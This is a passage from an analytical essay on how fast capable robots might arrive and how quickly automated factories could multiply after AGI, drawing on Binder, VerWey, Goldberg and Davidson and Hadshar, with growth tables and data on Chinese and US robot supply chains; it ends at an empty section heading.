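The strongest claim comes from the Chinese battery maker CATL, which says the humanoids it uses to plug connectors into battery packs are 99% reliable at human speed. Rivière and Denain find this notable because the connectors hang on flexible cables, which twist and sag and are hard for robots to handle. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked the figure.

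The best-known Western trial put humanoids from the Californian company Figure into BMW's plant in South Carolina. By Figure's own account, published in November 2025, its robots worked there for more than 1,250 hours and placed over 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding, three for each of about 30,000 cars. That averages a part every 50 seconds. The robots worked on a real production line, but they handled the same few parts in the same place, which a fixed arm could have done. The trial is therefore better evidence of endurance than of versatility. Figure said the part that failed most often was the forearm, which packs motors and wiring into a small space.

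In another demonstration, a Figure robot sorted packages for an hour of uncut video with about 95% accuracy, at a quarter of an average worker's speed. Non-humanoid robots do better. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that works in an area without people, picks and stows warehouse items at close to human speed and calls for help when it gets stuck. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse systems of this kind exceed 99% reliability and may reach 99.9%.

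These robots perform well enough to interest a firm with a labour shortage, and perhaps an army, but not nearly well enough to run a factory without its workers.

### The shortage of data

The best-known explanation for the gap is that robots have too little data to learn from. Goldberg estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (*Science Robotics*, 2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large AI model. Robots need video paired with the matching motor commands, and the largest such dataset he knew of held about one year of data. At that rate of collection, he writes, it would take 100,000 years to produce a general-purpose robot with as much training data as ChatGPT.

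Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* reports that one of Meta's Llama models was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. That is roughly 11 trillion words, which would take a person reading 240 words a minute, day and night, about 89,000 years to finish.

The second number is already out of date. *XPolicyLab* (2026), a paper on testing robot models, cites a Xiaomi model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, which is over 11 years. Datasets would reach 100,000 years' worth in under four years if they kept growing elevenfold a year, or in about thirteen if they only doubled each year. Neither rate can be counted on, because someone must be paid for each extra hour of remote operation, but Goldberg's 100,000-year wait assumes that the pace of data collection never changes.

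He also explains why two obvious shortcuts disappoint:

- **Simulation** works well for robots that fly or walk, and poorly for robots that handle objects. Grasping depends on friction, tiny deformations and shifting points of contact, which nobody can model accurately enough. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass or drops it.
- **Internet video** is plentiful, with about 35,000 years of it on YouTube. But a flat video does not record the exact movement of fingers in three dimensions, and researchers cannot yet recover it reliably.

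Goldberg proposes combining AI with conventional engineering to put robots to paid work now, and letting them collect data on the job. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. He has a commercial interest in this approach, but it is sensible. It would favour firms that already have warehouses and production lines where robots can work. A company with an excellent model but no such sites might have to buy data or access from them.

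The replies dispute both the size of the gap and its importance. In May 2025, roboticists debated on stage in Atlanta whether data would solve their field, and Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the arguments in *Data will solve robotics and automation*. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* quotes one view that solving robotics may take decades and will probably need both data and engineered models. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a robotics blog post by itcanthink, leans the other way.

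Results since then support part of the optimists' case. π0.7 was built on a network already trained on web images and text, so it started with general knowledge about objects such as fridges and cups. The variety of robot data also seems to matter more than the number of hours. When Ai and colleagues trained a model without the most varied fifth of their robot data, it did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Removing a random fifth instead made little difference. If this holds at larger scales, robots may need far less than 100,000 years of experience, provided that it comes from enough different places.

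Computing power is not currently holding robots back. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* cites Epoch's finding that the largest robotic manipulation models are trained with about 1% of the computing power used for leading models in other fields. If enough training data became available, an AI company could scale up training about a hundredfold with the chips it already has.

### Hands and touch

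People thread a nut or plug in a cable largely by feel, but most robots rely on cameras. The robots in the π0.7 tests all gripped objects with two flat jaws.

Such jaws are good enough for folding shirts, making espresso and peeling vegetables, but they do worse when parts must fit together tightly. Physical Intelligence's robot can turn a key in a lock, but it takes about five times as long as a person, and its success rate on a set of similarly hard tasks averaged around 52%. Nobody has shown it opening a lock it had not trained on. Amazon gave its Vulcan robot force sensors so that it can detect when it is pressing too hard on a full compartment.

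*Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes moving and placing things from what VerWey calls dexterous intelligence, meaning insertion, threading and the use of force feedback. He thinks the gap between them causes the most trouble in aerospace and defence, where factories make many different products in small numbers and keep changing their tools. If he is right, a state would find it harder to make weapons without workers than to make cars without them.

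The missing parts exist but are hard to mass-produce. Financial analysts cited by VerWey point to touch sensors, sensors that measure force and twisting force in every direction, and planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong, straight push.

### Reliability, batteries and cost

A robot that is reliable at each step can still fail often at a long job. If a job has 20 steps and nobody catches the mistakes, a robot that succeeds at 95% of steps gets the whole job right 36% of the time. At 99% per step it gets the job right 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98%. Robots that notice and repair their own errors, as Figure's sorting robot did, do better. But compounding errors explain why warehouse picking, which repeats one short step, reached customers before furniture assembly did.

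Batteries limit how long mobile robots can work. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough ground. VerWey puts the typical humanoid battery at 2–4 kilowatt-hours, a few per cent of an electric car's capacity. Short battery life hardly matters in a factory, where a robot can plug in or swap packs, but it matters a great deal on a building site or a farm, and even more on a battlefield.

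A humanoid robot costs $50,000 to $500,000, according to VerWey. The Chinese firm Unitree already sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock at human speed and replaced a worker paid $30 an hour. The table repeats his calculation for slower robots and for one priced at $200,000, which the Stanford review gives as the high end of average humanoid prices in 2024.

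| Speed compared with a worker | $30,000 robot pays back in | $200,000 robot pays back in |
|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 6 weeks | 40 weeks |
| One quarter | 24 weeks | 3 years |
| One tenth | 60 weeks | 7.6 years |

These calculations leave out electricity, repairs and supervision. Supervision can be a large expense. A robot working at quarter speed does $7.50 worth of work an hour, so if it needs a $30-an-hour operator 8% of the time, the operator costs $2.40 an hour, or about a third of the value of the robot's work. Even so, a cheap robot at quarter speed would be a good investment. Price is a serious obstacle only while robots are also slow or unreliable, but most robots today are both.

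### Would an AI that can do all remote work close the gap?

Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, would also be able to operate robots. He reasons that remote work includes animation and mechanical engineering, so an AI that can do all of it must already be good at spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. Steering a machine from a distance uses the same skills. People have done skilled physical work this way since the late 1940s, when they began handling radioactive material with remote manipulators, and they have since built undersea structures and performed surgery. Binder concludes that the machines were already good enough but lacked a cheap operator.

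He also doesn't think robots need human hands. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers operated by a cable. Engineers could mount tools directly on a robot's arm and redesign production to require less dexterity.

VerWey stresses that batteries, motors and sensors improve far more slowly than software. Each robot maker chooses its own parts, so suppliers fill small orders on slim margins and give priority to larger customers such as aircraft makers. When a part breaks, finding out why is slow and expensive. He adds that humanoids in 2026 can run half marathons but struggle to find their way down a street on their own.

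VerWey and Binder are partly answering different questions, since VerWey assesses robots with the AI of 2026 and Binder assumes an AI that nobody has built. If Binder's AI existed, much of VerWey's economic case would weaken, because robots that paid for themselves in weeks would attract the large, standard orders that suppliers now lack. Filling those orders would still take years, but that delay is part of the build-out lag. The hardware case would then narrow to whether existing hands, sensors and joints could do most physical work under a perfect operator, and how long they would last.

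Binder's historical examples are mixed evidence. Early nuclear manipulators let operators feel what they were touching through the mechanical linkage between their hands and the tongs (*Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, 2026). When engineers later replaced the linkage with an electrical connection, they tried to restore that feeling. *Tactile Robotics* (2025) traces the first artificial sensors able to transmit a pattern of touch to that effort. Even the split hook passes some sensation to its wearer through the pull of the cable. Surgery supports Binder, however, because for about two decades surgeons using the da Vinci robot did very delicate work almost entirely by sight.

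If today's robots could do most physical work under competent control, a factory in Ohio could hire operators in a low-wage country to run them over the internet, and wage differences are large enough to make that attractive. So far this has happened only on a small scale, as in Japan, where workers in Manila take over shelf-stocking robots that get into trouble. Binder himself says that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, which suggests that the machines were slow, expensive or clumsy even under human control. He could fairly reply that signal delays get in the way and that nobody mass-produces robots for so small a market, but the rarity of this trade still counts against the claim that hardware is no bottleneck at all.

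Experiments could settle more of this than history can. The most direct one would have practised human operators use current robots to do a long list of ordinary factory and repair jobs. An AI that can do all remote work should at least match those operators, so their results would show how much the existing hardware allows. Physical Intelligence has run a small version, in which ten expert operators with an average of 375 hours' experience folded shirts using a pair of heavy industrial arms. None of them had tried the job on those arms before. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, and the AI model π0.7, which had no laundry training on those arms either, succeeded 80% of the time. The AI therefore controlled the arms about as well as people did, as Binder would expect. But both failed about one time in five at something most adults can do by hand, which suggests that the arms, or the way the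 operators steered them, limited performance. These were the operators' first attempts, and nobody has published results after a month of practice.

A second kind of evidence comes from changing a robot's software but not its hardware. In *LM-X*, the developers' model raised average success on three tasks from 33.3% to 85.0%, using the same robot and task-specific training data. Gains of that size suggest that current robots have a good deal of unused ability. If success rates eventually stalled at similar levels across laboratories despite new models, hardware would be the more likely limit. Records of how many hours robots run between breakdowns would also help, since better software can't repair a worn forearm, but companies rarely publish them.

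Another useful test is whether a general AI model can control a robot's movements from moment to moment without special training on robot data. OraCore's *Anthropic’s robodog test shows physical agentic AI is arriving* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model handled most of the work around getting a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, but failed at the fetching itself, which required constant adjustment to what the dog could see. If Binder's argument is right, this failure will disappear as general models improve. If they came to do nearly all office work and still could not fetch the ball, the first step of his argument would be wrong.

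On present evidence, Binder seems right that control is the larger obstacle for moving, sorting and simple assembly. VerWey's case is stronger for fine assembly, repair and outdoor work, which an actor would need to automate before it could do without skilled workers. A capability lag of a year or two after AGI looks plausible for the first group of tasks, but it could be several times longer for the second.

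### When forecasters expect capable robots

Few forecasts give dates, and most of those concern money rather than ability. VerWey cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of a $38 billion market for humanoids in 2035 and a Morgan Stanley forecast of $5 trillion by 2050, which imply robots with very different abilities. Technology executives are bolder. The Robot Report says that Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, expect humanoids to perform surgery and replace factory workers within a few years. Both sell products that depend on such progress. Bayesian Investor's forecast of around 2030 and *AI 2027*'s forecast of 2028 are about as early.

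VerWey writes that it would be "a welcome surprise" if an affordable humanoid could outperform people within ten years, or by about 2036. Goldberg accepts that general-purpose robots will be common one day and hopes to live to see it, but he gives no date.

Past missed targets are a reason for caution about the bolder forecasts. In 2011 Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, announced a plan to have a million robots in its factories by 2014, but by 2016 it had only 40,000. Foxconn was spending its own money to automate its own plants and had a strong incentive to succeed. However, it had to program each motion in advance, an expense that robot foundation models are supposed to remove, so its failure is weaker evidence about robots that can learn.

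Binder does not say when his robots will arrive either. He writes that nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050, and his claim concerns only what happens after it does. He and VerWey could therefore both be right, with robots staying clumsy into the mid-2030s and then improving very fast once better AI is available to run them.

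## How fast robots and factories could multiply

For a large economy, the build-out lag ends only when there are millions of capable robots, with the factories, mines and power stations to keep them working. Its length depends mainly on how quickly machines can make more machines. Today's industrial powers have a generation to adapt if the number of machines doubles every ten years, but only about one government's term of office if it doubles every year.

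### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to pass through three stages. The first is a one-time gain from AI directing human labour. In the second, fully autonomous robot factories take over. The factories and their machines would reproduce as a group, making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no robot would need to be able to build a copy of itself. Many early robots may have a human shape because today's tools and buildings are made for people, but later ones could take whatever shape works best. In the third stage, nanotechnology, tiny machines would assemble things from atoms and molecules. Davidson and Hadshar expect industry to move that way because small things are quicker to build, much as bacteria multiply faster than mammals.

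The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar think that self-reproducing factories would double much faster than this from the start and then speed up, because firms learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, and cheaper robots multiply faster. In most of the industries they looked at, costs halve after production doubles one to ten times. They found no trustworthy figures for robots, and guess that the stock will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

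If the first three doublings take a year each and the doubling time halves after every three, any number of doublings would fit inside six years. Real growth would hit a physical limit long before that. Davidson and Hadshar think complex machines might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They also calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots using 100 watts each, about a billion times as many humanoids as had been built by 2025. That leaves room for about thirty doublings, but few industries have cost records over anything like that range, so any estimate of the final speed is close to a guess.

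Rivals would have to respond during the first few doublings, and those depend on ordinary factories.

### Two quick estimates of the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. Both methods assume today's machinery and abundant, cheap AI to run it, so they count the doubling time from the end of the capability lag.

One way to estimate how fast robots and factories could multiply is to compare the value of what factories produce in a year with what the factories are worth. A billion-dollar factory that makes a billion dollars' worth of new equipment a year could build a factory of equal value in about a year. The other way is to calculate how long a robot has to work to pay for another robot.

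| Method | Step | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Factory output | US manufacturers add $2.6 trillion of value a year using $5.4 trillion of capital | 2 years |
| Factory output | Robots and rapid construction cost extra, but plants run day and night | still about 2 years |
| Factory output | AI management makes plants 2–4 times as productive | 6–12 months |
| Robot payback | A $100,000 robot does $240,000 worth of work a year | 5 months |
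| Robot payback | Robots need new factories, and somebody must build them quickly | 1–2 years |
| Robot payback | AI does the cognitive work that may account for half of a robot's cost | about 1 year or less |

The note misprints its two manufacturing figures in billions of dollars, but official data show they should be in trillions. Manufacturers added $2,684.5 billion of value in 2022, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025), which reprints data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). The capital figure must also be in trillions. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes BEA data, puts all US private fixed assets at $66.4 trillion in 2022, including $579 billion in hotels and other accommodation. Factories can't be worth only a hundredth as much as hotels, as a figure of $5.4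 billion would imply. These totals make $5.4 trillion plausible but don't confirm it exactly. The misprint doesn't affect the answer, because it cancels out when one figure is divided by the other.

Strictly, dividing capital by annual output gives a payback time. If new factories start producing at once, growth compounds and the stock doubles in 69% of that time, or about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital also wears out each year, the doubling time rises to about 1.7 years. The two corrections roughly cancel, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumed gain from AI management. Davidson and Hadshar had already included better management in their estimate for AI-directed human labour, so adding the two gains together would count it twice.

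The estimate that a robot does $240,000 of work a year starts from a manual worker's pay of about $40,000. That pay is multiplied by three because the robot works day and night, and by two because a good AI would make it more productive than the average worker. The five-month payback is too short, however, because the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Firms usually spread that cost over many years of production. If a firm spreads it over ten years but the number of robots has to double in one, each robot has to cover ten times as much of the factory's cost.

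This adjustment is easy to check. Let *T* be the payback time in years and *f* the factory's share of a robot's cost today. In thousands of dollars, the robot has paid for its successor when

```
240 × T = 100 × (1 − f + 10f/T)
```

*T* is 1.1 years if the factory accounts for 20% of the cost and 1.6 years if it accounts for half. Both figures exclude any extra cost of building quickly, and both fall within Davidson and Hadshar's range of one to two years. They put less weight on this method than on the other. They also hedge the overall result, giving "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years at times of high demand, with human workers making them.

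### What the whole supply chain allows

Both methods cover only one part of the economy. A robot factory needs steel, and a steel mill needs ore and electricity. A power station costs far more than a car plant relative to its annual output. A power supply that doubles slowly would limit growth even if car plants pay for themselves quickly.

Binder handles this with input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into the metal, and the entry for aircraft lists the aluminium. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables show the buildings and equipment each industry holds. The most detailed American tables cover about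 400 industries and describe the economy of 2017.

From such tables one can calculate the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. It is the fastest rate at which an economy can keep growing if it puts everything it makes, beyond materials and replacements, into more capacity. A toy economy shows how this works. It has 1,250 identical machines:

1. Of these, 500 make machines, at a rate of two each per year. The other 750 make just enough steel to supply them.
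2. In a year the economy makes 1,000 new machines, and 125 old ones wear out.
3. The net gain is 875 machines, or 70% of the original stock. If the new machines divide between the two jobs in the same proportions, growth continues at 70% a year. At that rate, compounding continuously, the stock doubles in just under a year (0.693 divided by 0.7).

The proportions matter. If the owner moves 100 machines from steel to machine-making, steel runs short. The remaining 650 steelmakers can support only about 867 new machines, and growth falls to 59%. The von Neumann rate belongs to the one mix of industries that has neither shortages nor waste. For hundreds of industries, the calculation looks for the largest *g* that satisfies

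```
x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x
```

Here *x* lists the output of each industry, *A* the materials each one uses, *D* the replacement of worn-out equipment, and *B* the buildings and machines each needs per unit of output.

Binder sets out the full calculation in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (he revised the first in May 2026), adding the complications one at a time. The table converts the series' growth rates into doubling times in years.

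| Included in the calculation | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock, with normal stops | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Plus the cost of robots and AI chips | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Plus construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Plus consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder thinks an economy run by robots would fall between the last two columns. He claims that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. He got similar results using tables for other advanced economies. He assumes no new technology apart from the automation itself, and argues that the real rate would probably be higher because engineers designed 2017's methods for human workers at human wages.

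He also writes that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, which is on the optimistic side. That implies doubling every 10 months at full reinvestment, close to his rate before construction delays. The bottom row of the table includes the delays, and a similar level of saving there gives a doubling time of 2.2 years with plants running around the clock.

In the economy Binder describes, making robots takes only 1.4% of output, and data centres take another 0.5%. His table shows that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years with plants running around the clock. That seems significant, although Binder concludes that it would not affect growth significantly. His figure for the cost of AI could also be wrong by more than a factor of ten, because it depends on an estimate of the computing power needed to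 match a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate covers four orders of magnitude.

### Why today's economy doesn't already do this

In an ordinary economy, extra machines soon become of little use because there is nobody to operate them. In a fully automated economy, machines also do the workers' jobs, so doubling the capital doubles the output. The growth rate then equals the share of output reinvested times the output per unit of capital, minus the rate at which capital wears out. This rate is constant if technology is fixed and rises if technology improves.

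Economic growth depends heavily on how much output is reinvested, as rough US figures for 2022 show. GDP was $26.0 trillion and private fixed assets were $66.4 trillion, so each dollar of capital produced about 39 cents a year. Americans reinvest about a fifth of output, or 8 cents, and perhaps 5 cents of that replaces what wears out. This leaves growth of about 3%, near the actual rate. If Americans reinvested everything and there were no shortage of workers, growth would be about 34% and the economy would double in two years. If they reinvested half, doubling would take nearly five years.

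Binder gets faster growth because he assumes an economy that builds no houses, shops or hotels. That is the right assumption for estimating the maximum possible rate, but a real country would struggle to meet it because its people will want some housing. Automation makes fast growth possible, but owners or governments still have to choose to reinvest most of the output in steel and machinery.

### Getting there from today's economy

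These rates describe an economy that is already arranged for growth. An investor or government would have to start from today's economy, which has hardly any autonomous factories. The simplest way to model this is to suppose that the country puts a share *s* of its yearly output *Y* into a new autonomous sector, which begins with nothing and reinvests everything it makes. If the sector grows at rate *g*, its capital after *t* years is

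```
K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)
```

The first term is the contribution from outside, and the second is compound growth. If the sector doubles every year, *g* is 0.693. With *s* at 5%, its capital is worth 7% of a year's national output after one year, 22% after two, 50% after three and 108% after four. The table gives the time until the sector's capital equals one year of national output.

| Autonomous sector doubles every | *s* = 5% | *s* = 1% | *s* = 0.1% |
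|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.9 years | 6.1 years | 9.4 years |
| 2 years | 6.0 years | 10.3 years | 16.9 years |
| 3 years | 7.5 years | 13.8 years | 23.6 years |

If the robot and factory sector doubles every year, a country that invests a fiftieth as much reaches the same scale less than six years later, because outside money matters only at the start and the sector soon funds most of its own investment. A slow doubling time sets a country back more, because it lengthens every later stage too.

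Matching the old economy's output, which doubles the total, takes slightly longer than accumulating capital equal to a year's output. With annual doubling, it takes 4.4 years at *s* = 5% and 6.7 years at 1%.

Binder's own model of the transition has 71 industries, each starting at its present size, and no separate new sector. Electricity output doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two. Power is among the slowest industries to expand because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. Robot production goes from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. In two quite different models, then, the first doubling takes about four years and later doublings come faster. Both models assume an annual doubling rate, however, so the similar results are not evidence that the rate is right.

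The simple formula also treats investment as money, while a new factory needs particular goods. *The AI Industrial Explosion* lists how the mix of output would have to change:

| Industry | Share of output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
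| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

At *s* = 5%, a sector buying goods in these proportions would need roughly three-quarters of all the machinery American firms now make. Other customers would have to go without, or the sector would have to start smaller. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machine tools and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive at first. He thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasts. The early build-out would therefore give workers more bargaining power for a time, just when an actor seeking dominance was trying to stop depending on them.

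*AI 2027* has a faster timetable, with production reaching a million robots a month by the end of the first year of building, but it assumes that a superintelligent AI is improving the technology, which Binder leaves out. Without that help, about four years seems a reasonable central estimate for a large economy to double its electricity supply once robots are capable, if the country invests heavily and nothing blocks the work. Six to ten years is more likely if investment is around 1% of output or the number of machines doubles only every two years. A state that only needs enough robots for one arms industry could convert existing plants and finish much sooner.

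### Delays that money can shorten

Binder modeled several obstacles by assuming that the affected industries need more capital or wait longer for it. The table's baseline is an economy that runs its plants around the clock and doubles in 0.9 years.

| Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Mining and drilling need twice as much capital | 1.0 years |
| Mining and drilling need five times as much | 1.4 years |
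| Mining and drilling need twenty times as much | 4.2 years |
| All power comes from nuclear plants | 1.4 years |
| All power comes from solar panels with four hours of batteries | 1.5 years |
| New buildings wait a year on average before they are useful, and equipment waits five weeks | 1.2 years |
| New buildings wait two years on average, and equipment waits five weeks | 1.4 years |

Declining ore quality slows growth only slightly in these results, by about two percentage points a year. As miners turn to poorer ore, copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two to three times as much capital over the first few doublings, and iron about 1.5 times as much. Oil is a bigger problem. Building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the reserves, and burning coal instead would do enormous damage to the climate. The solar figure is probably too optimistic because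 it assumes four hours of battery storage, which is not enough to run a steel mill through the night.

Forethought also guesses that resources will not stop growth, because resource shortages have never capped GDP. One reader replied that people spent most of history at the limit of what their land could feed. The reader is right about farming societies, which had few substitutes for land. An industrial economy can replace copper wire with aluminium and oil with uranium, so recent history is the better guide for the first few doublings, though it may not be for the twentieth doubling.

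Construction times are only a moderate obstacle to rapid growth. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. On average, materials sit in an unfinished building for only about half the construction period, because workers install some of them near the end. Even if buildings took four years to construct, the economy would therefore still double in about 1.4 years.

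In all of these cases, output still doubles within about four years. Growth would return to normal rates only if it were limited by something that extra capital cannot buy.

### Obstacles that money may not remove

Tasks that robots cannot do could limit how fast production grows. Binder replies that people freed from all the other tasks can do the remaining ones. If humans have to do one task in 20, production can grow twentyfold, or just over four doublings, before it runs short of workers. He expects the machines to have learned the last tasks by then.

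This works if almost anyone can do the remaining tasks. Former accountants could not easily fill a job that only a few thousand people know how to do, such as polishing the mirrors in a chip-printing machine. Training might take years, and the experts might prefer to keep their knowledge scarce. Rapid growth may also arrive years before independence from human labour. An economy could grow twentyfold while humans still did one essential task in 20, and those humans could stop it by refusing to work.

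Specialised machines raise a similar problem. The American tables are detailed, but they still average across each industry. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. More money could get it to expand, but not quickly, because its suppliers have to expand first. Chips make up a small share of costs in Binder's economy, but a shortage could still hurt, because a cheap component can be indispensable. Robots could probably run on older chips, which more firms can make, so a shortage of the best ones would slow the economy without stopping it.

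Permits can delay a project for much longer than construction takes. SunZia, a power line from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 17 years to go from first plans to the start of construction in 2023. In a steadily growing economy, firms could apply years ahead and lose little by waiting. The first wave of projects would have no stock of approved sites, so permits would do the most harm during the transition, when electricity is already the slowest industry to expand. A determined government could change its own rules, but it is hard to predict whether a democracy would do so over the objections of people living nearby.

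Binder accepts that regulation would slow a build-out but doubts it could stop one, because the profits would be huge and a build-out banned in one place could move to another. However, a new site needs a grid, ports and suppliers, and a country without them would have to build them first.

The remaining factor is willingness to invest. Owners of automated factories have strong reasons to reinvest while returns are high, and a government in an arms race has even stronger ones. But investors have to believe in the boom before it starts, because they must order power stations several years before the robots that will use them exist. If the robots arrive late, the investors will lose a lot of money. Experiences like Foxconn's missed target of a million robots make boards cautious.

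### Possible, but how likely?

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. Someone who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum liked his work but objected that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible and "say very little about its likelihood". The criticism is fair, because the calculation assumes that machines can do all the work, and we can't learn when or whether they will from a 2017 input-output table.

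In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder writes that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right. He argues only against the belief that growth would stay at a few per cent even if machines could do everything. His case against that belief is strong, because he still gets growth many times faster than today's when he assumes expensive robots, poor ore and slow construction. A sceptic has to argue that robots will remain incapable, that something money can't buy will hold them back, or that people will choose to stop.

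*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, or doubling in about 2.6 years or less. They warn against high confidence because the prediction applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* predicts that AI will greatly accelerate science and technology, but its growth forecast is orders of magnitude below those of the explosive-growth theorists.

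An industrial explosion should eventually show up in economic statistics. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of one and compares each with its historical behaviour. As of June 2026, seven were neutral, three gave mild evidence of takeoff and two gave strong evidence, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". The two strong indicators are the share of income that goes to owners of capital and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both were rising long before the current AI boom, so they are weak evidence of anything new. Output and productivity are growing at normal rates.

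Three of the neutral and mild indicators bear more directly on robots and factories. The first is the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counted across the whole supply chain. At 100%, no human labour would remain anywhere in the chain, and the industry could reproduce itself. For electronics this share is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share for any industry is below its peak earlier this century. The second is electricity generation, which is growing slightly faster than usual. The third is real interest rates, which are somewhat high but within their historical range. People who expected to be much richer in ten years would want a higher return for saving now, so bond investors do not seem to be planning for an industrial explosion. Their view carries some weight because they have money at stake, but they have little experience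 of pricing such an event and could be wrong.

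## Who owns the factories and robots, and who controls their software

An industrial explosion would start from the factories, robots and suppliers that exist today, and China has more of them than any other country. The best AI models are American, and American firms design most of the chips that run them. A large robot workforce would therefore probably depend on companies in both countries. A robot's buyer may not fully control it if other firms keep supplying its software, computing power and parts for as long as it works.

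### Factories and industrial robots

China accounts for about 28% of the world's manufacturing by value added, according to World Bank data for recent years, compared with about 17% for the United States and around 5% each for Japan and Germany. Dollar figures understate China's physical output because Chinese goods tend to sell for less. China makes more than half of the world's steel, for example.

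Robots are more concentrated than factory output. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counted 5 million robots working in factories at the end of 2025, up 9% in a year (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). The count covers programmable arms and similar machines. Factories installed just over 600,000 new robots in 2025.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Share of world total | Change from 2024 |
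|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 59% | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | 6% | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | 6% | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 5% | −1% |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | 4% | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | 2% | +15% |

China installs as many robots in six weeks as the United States does in a year. China had 2,027,000 installed robots in 2024, according to Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025), while Japan had 450,500, according to The Robot Report. Adding the 2025 installations and allowing for scrapped machines gives China roughly 2.3 million, close to half of the world's robots.

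An industrial explosion needs machines that make machines, so the breakdown of robot installations by industry matters. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China's metal and machinery firms installed 78,700 robots in 2025, up 44%. That is twice as many as all American industries installed. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 also steers AI research towards physical uses, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

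China still buys many robots from foreign makers. Chinese makers supplied 195,000 of the 354,000 robots, or 55%, and foreign makers raised their sales by 27%. But leading foreign makers such as Japan's Fanuc and Switzerland's ABB have plants in Shanghai, which the Chinese government could take over. Chinese companies can also buy foreign makers, as the appliance maker Midea did with Kuka, Germany's best-known robot maker, in a deal that closed in 2017.

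None of this looks like the start of explosive growth yet. The IFR expects yearly robot installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which implies growth of about 7% a year from 2026.

### Motors, gears, magnets and batteries

A robot joint usually contains a motor, sensors and a reducer, a gearbox that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. More than half of the hundred most important suppliers of reducers, motors and 3D cameras are Chinese, according to *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026).

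One supplier with no substitute creates more dependence than fifty that compete with each other, so the number of firms is a poor measure of dependence. Japan's Nabtesco has long claimed to hold about 60% of the world market for the reducers in the joints of medium and large industrial robots. China's strongest positions are in materials and batteries. According to the International Energy Agency, it makes more than 90% of the world's supply of the strongest type of rare-earth magnet, which almost every compact robot motor uses, and more than three-quarters of the world's batteries.

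### Three counts of humanoid robots

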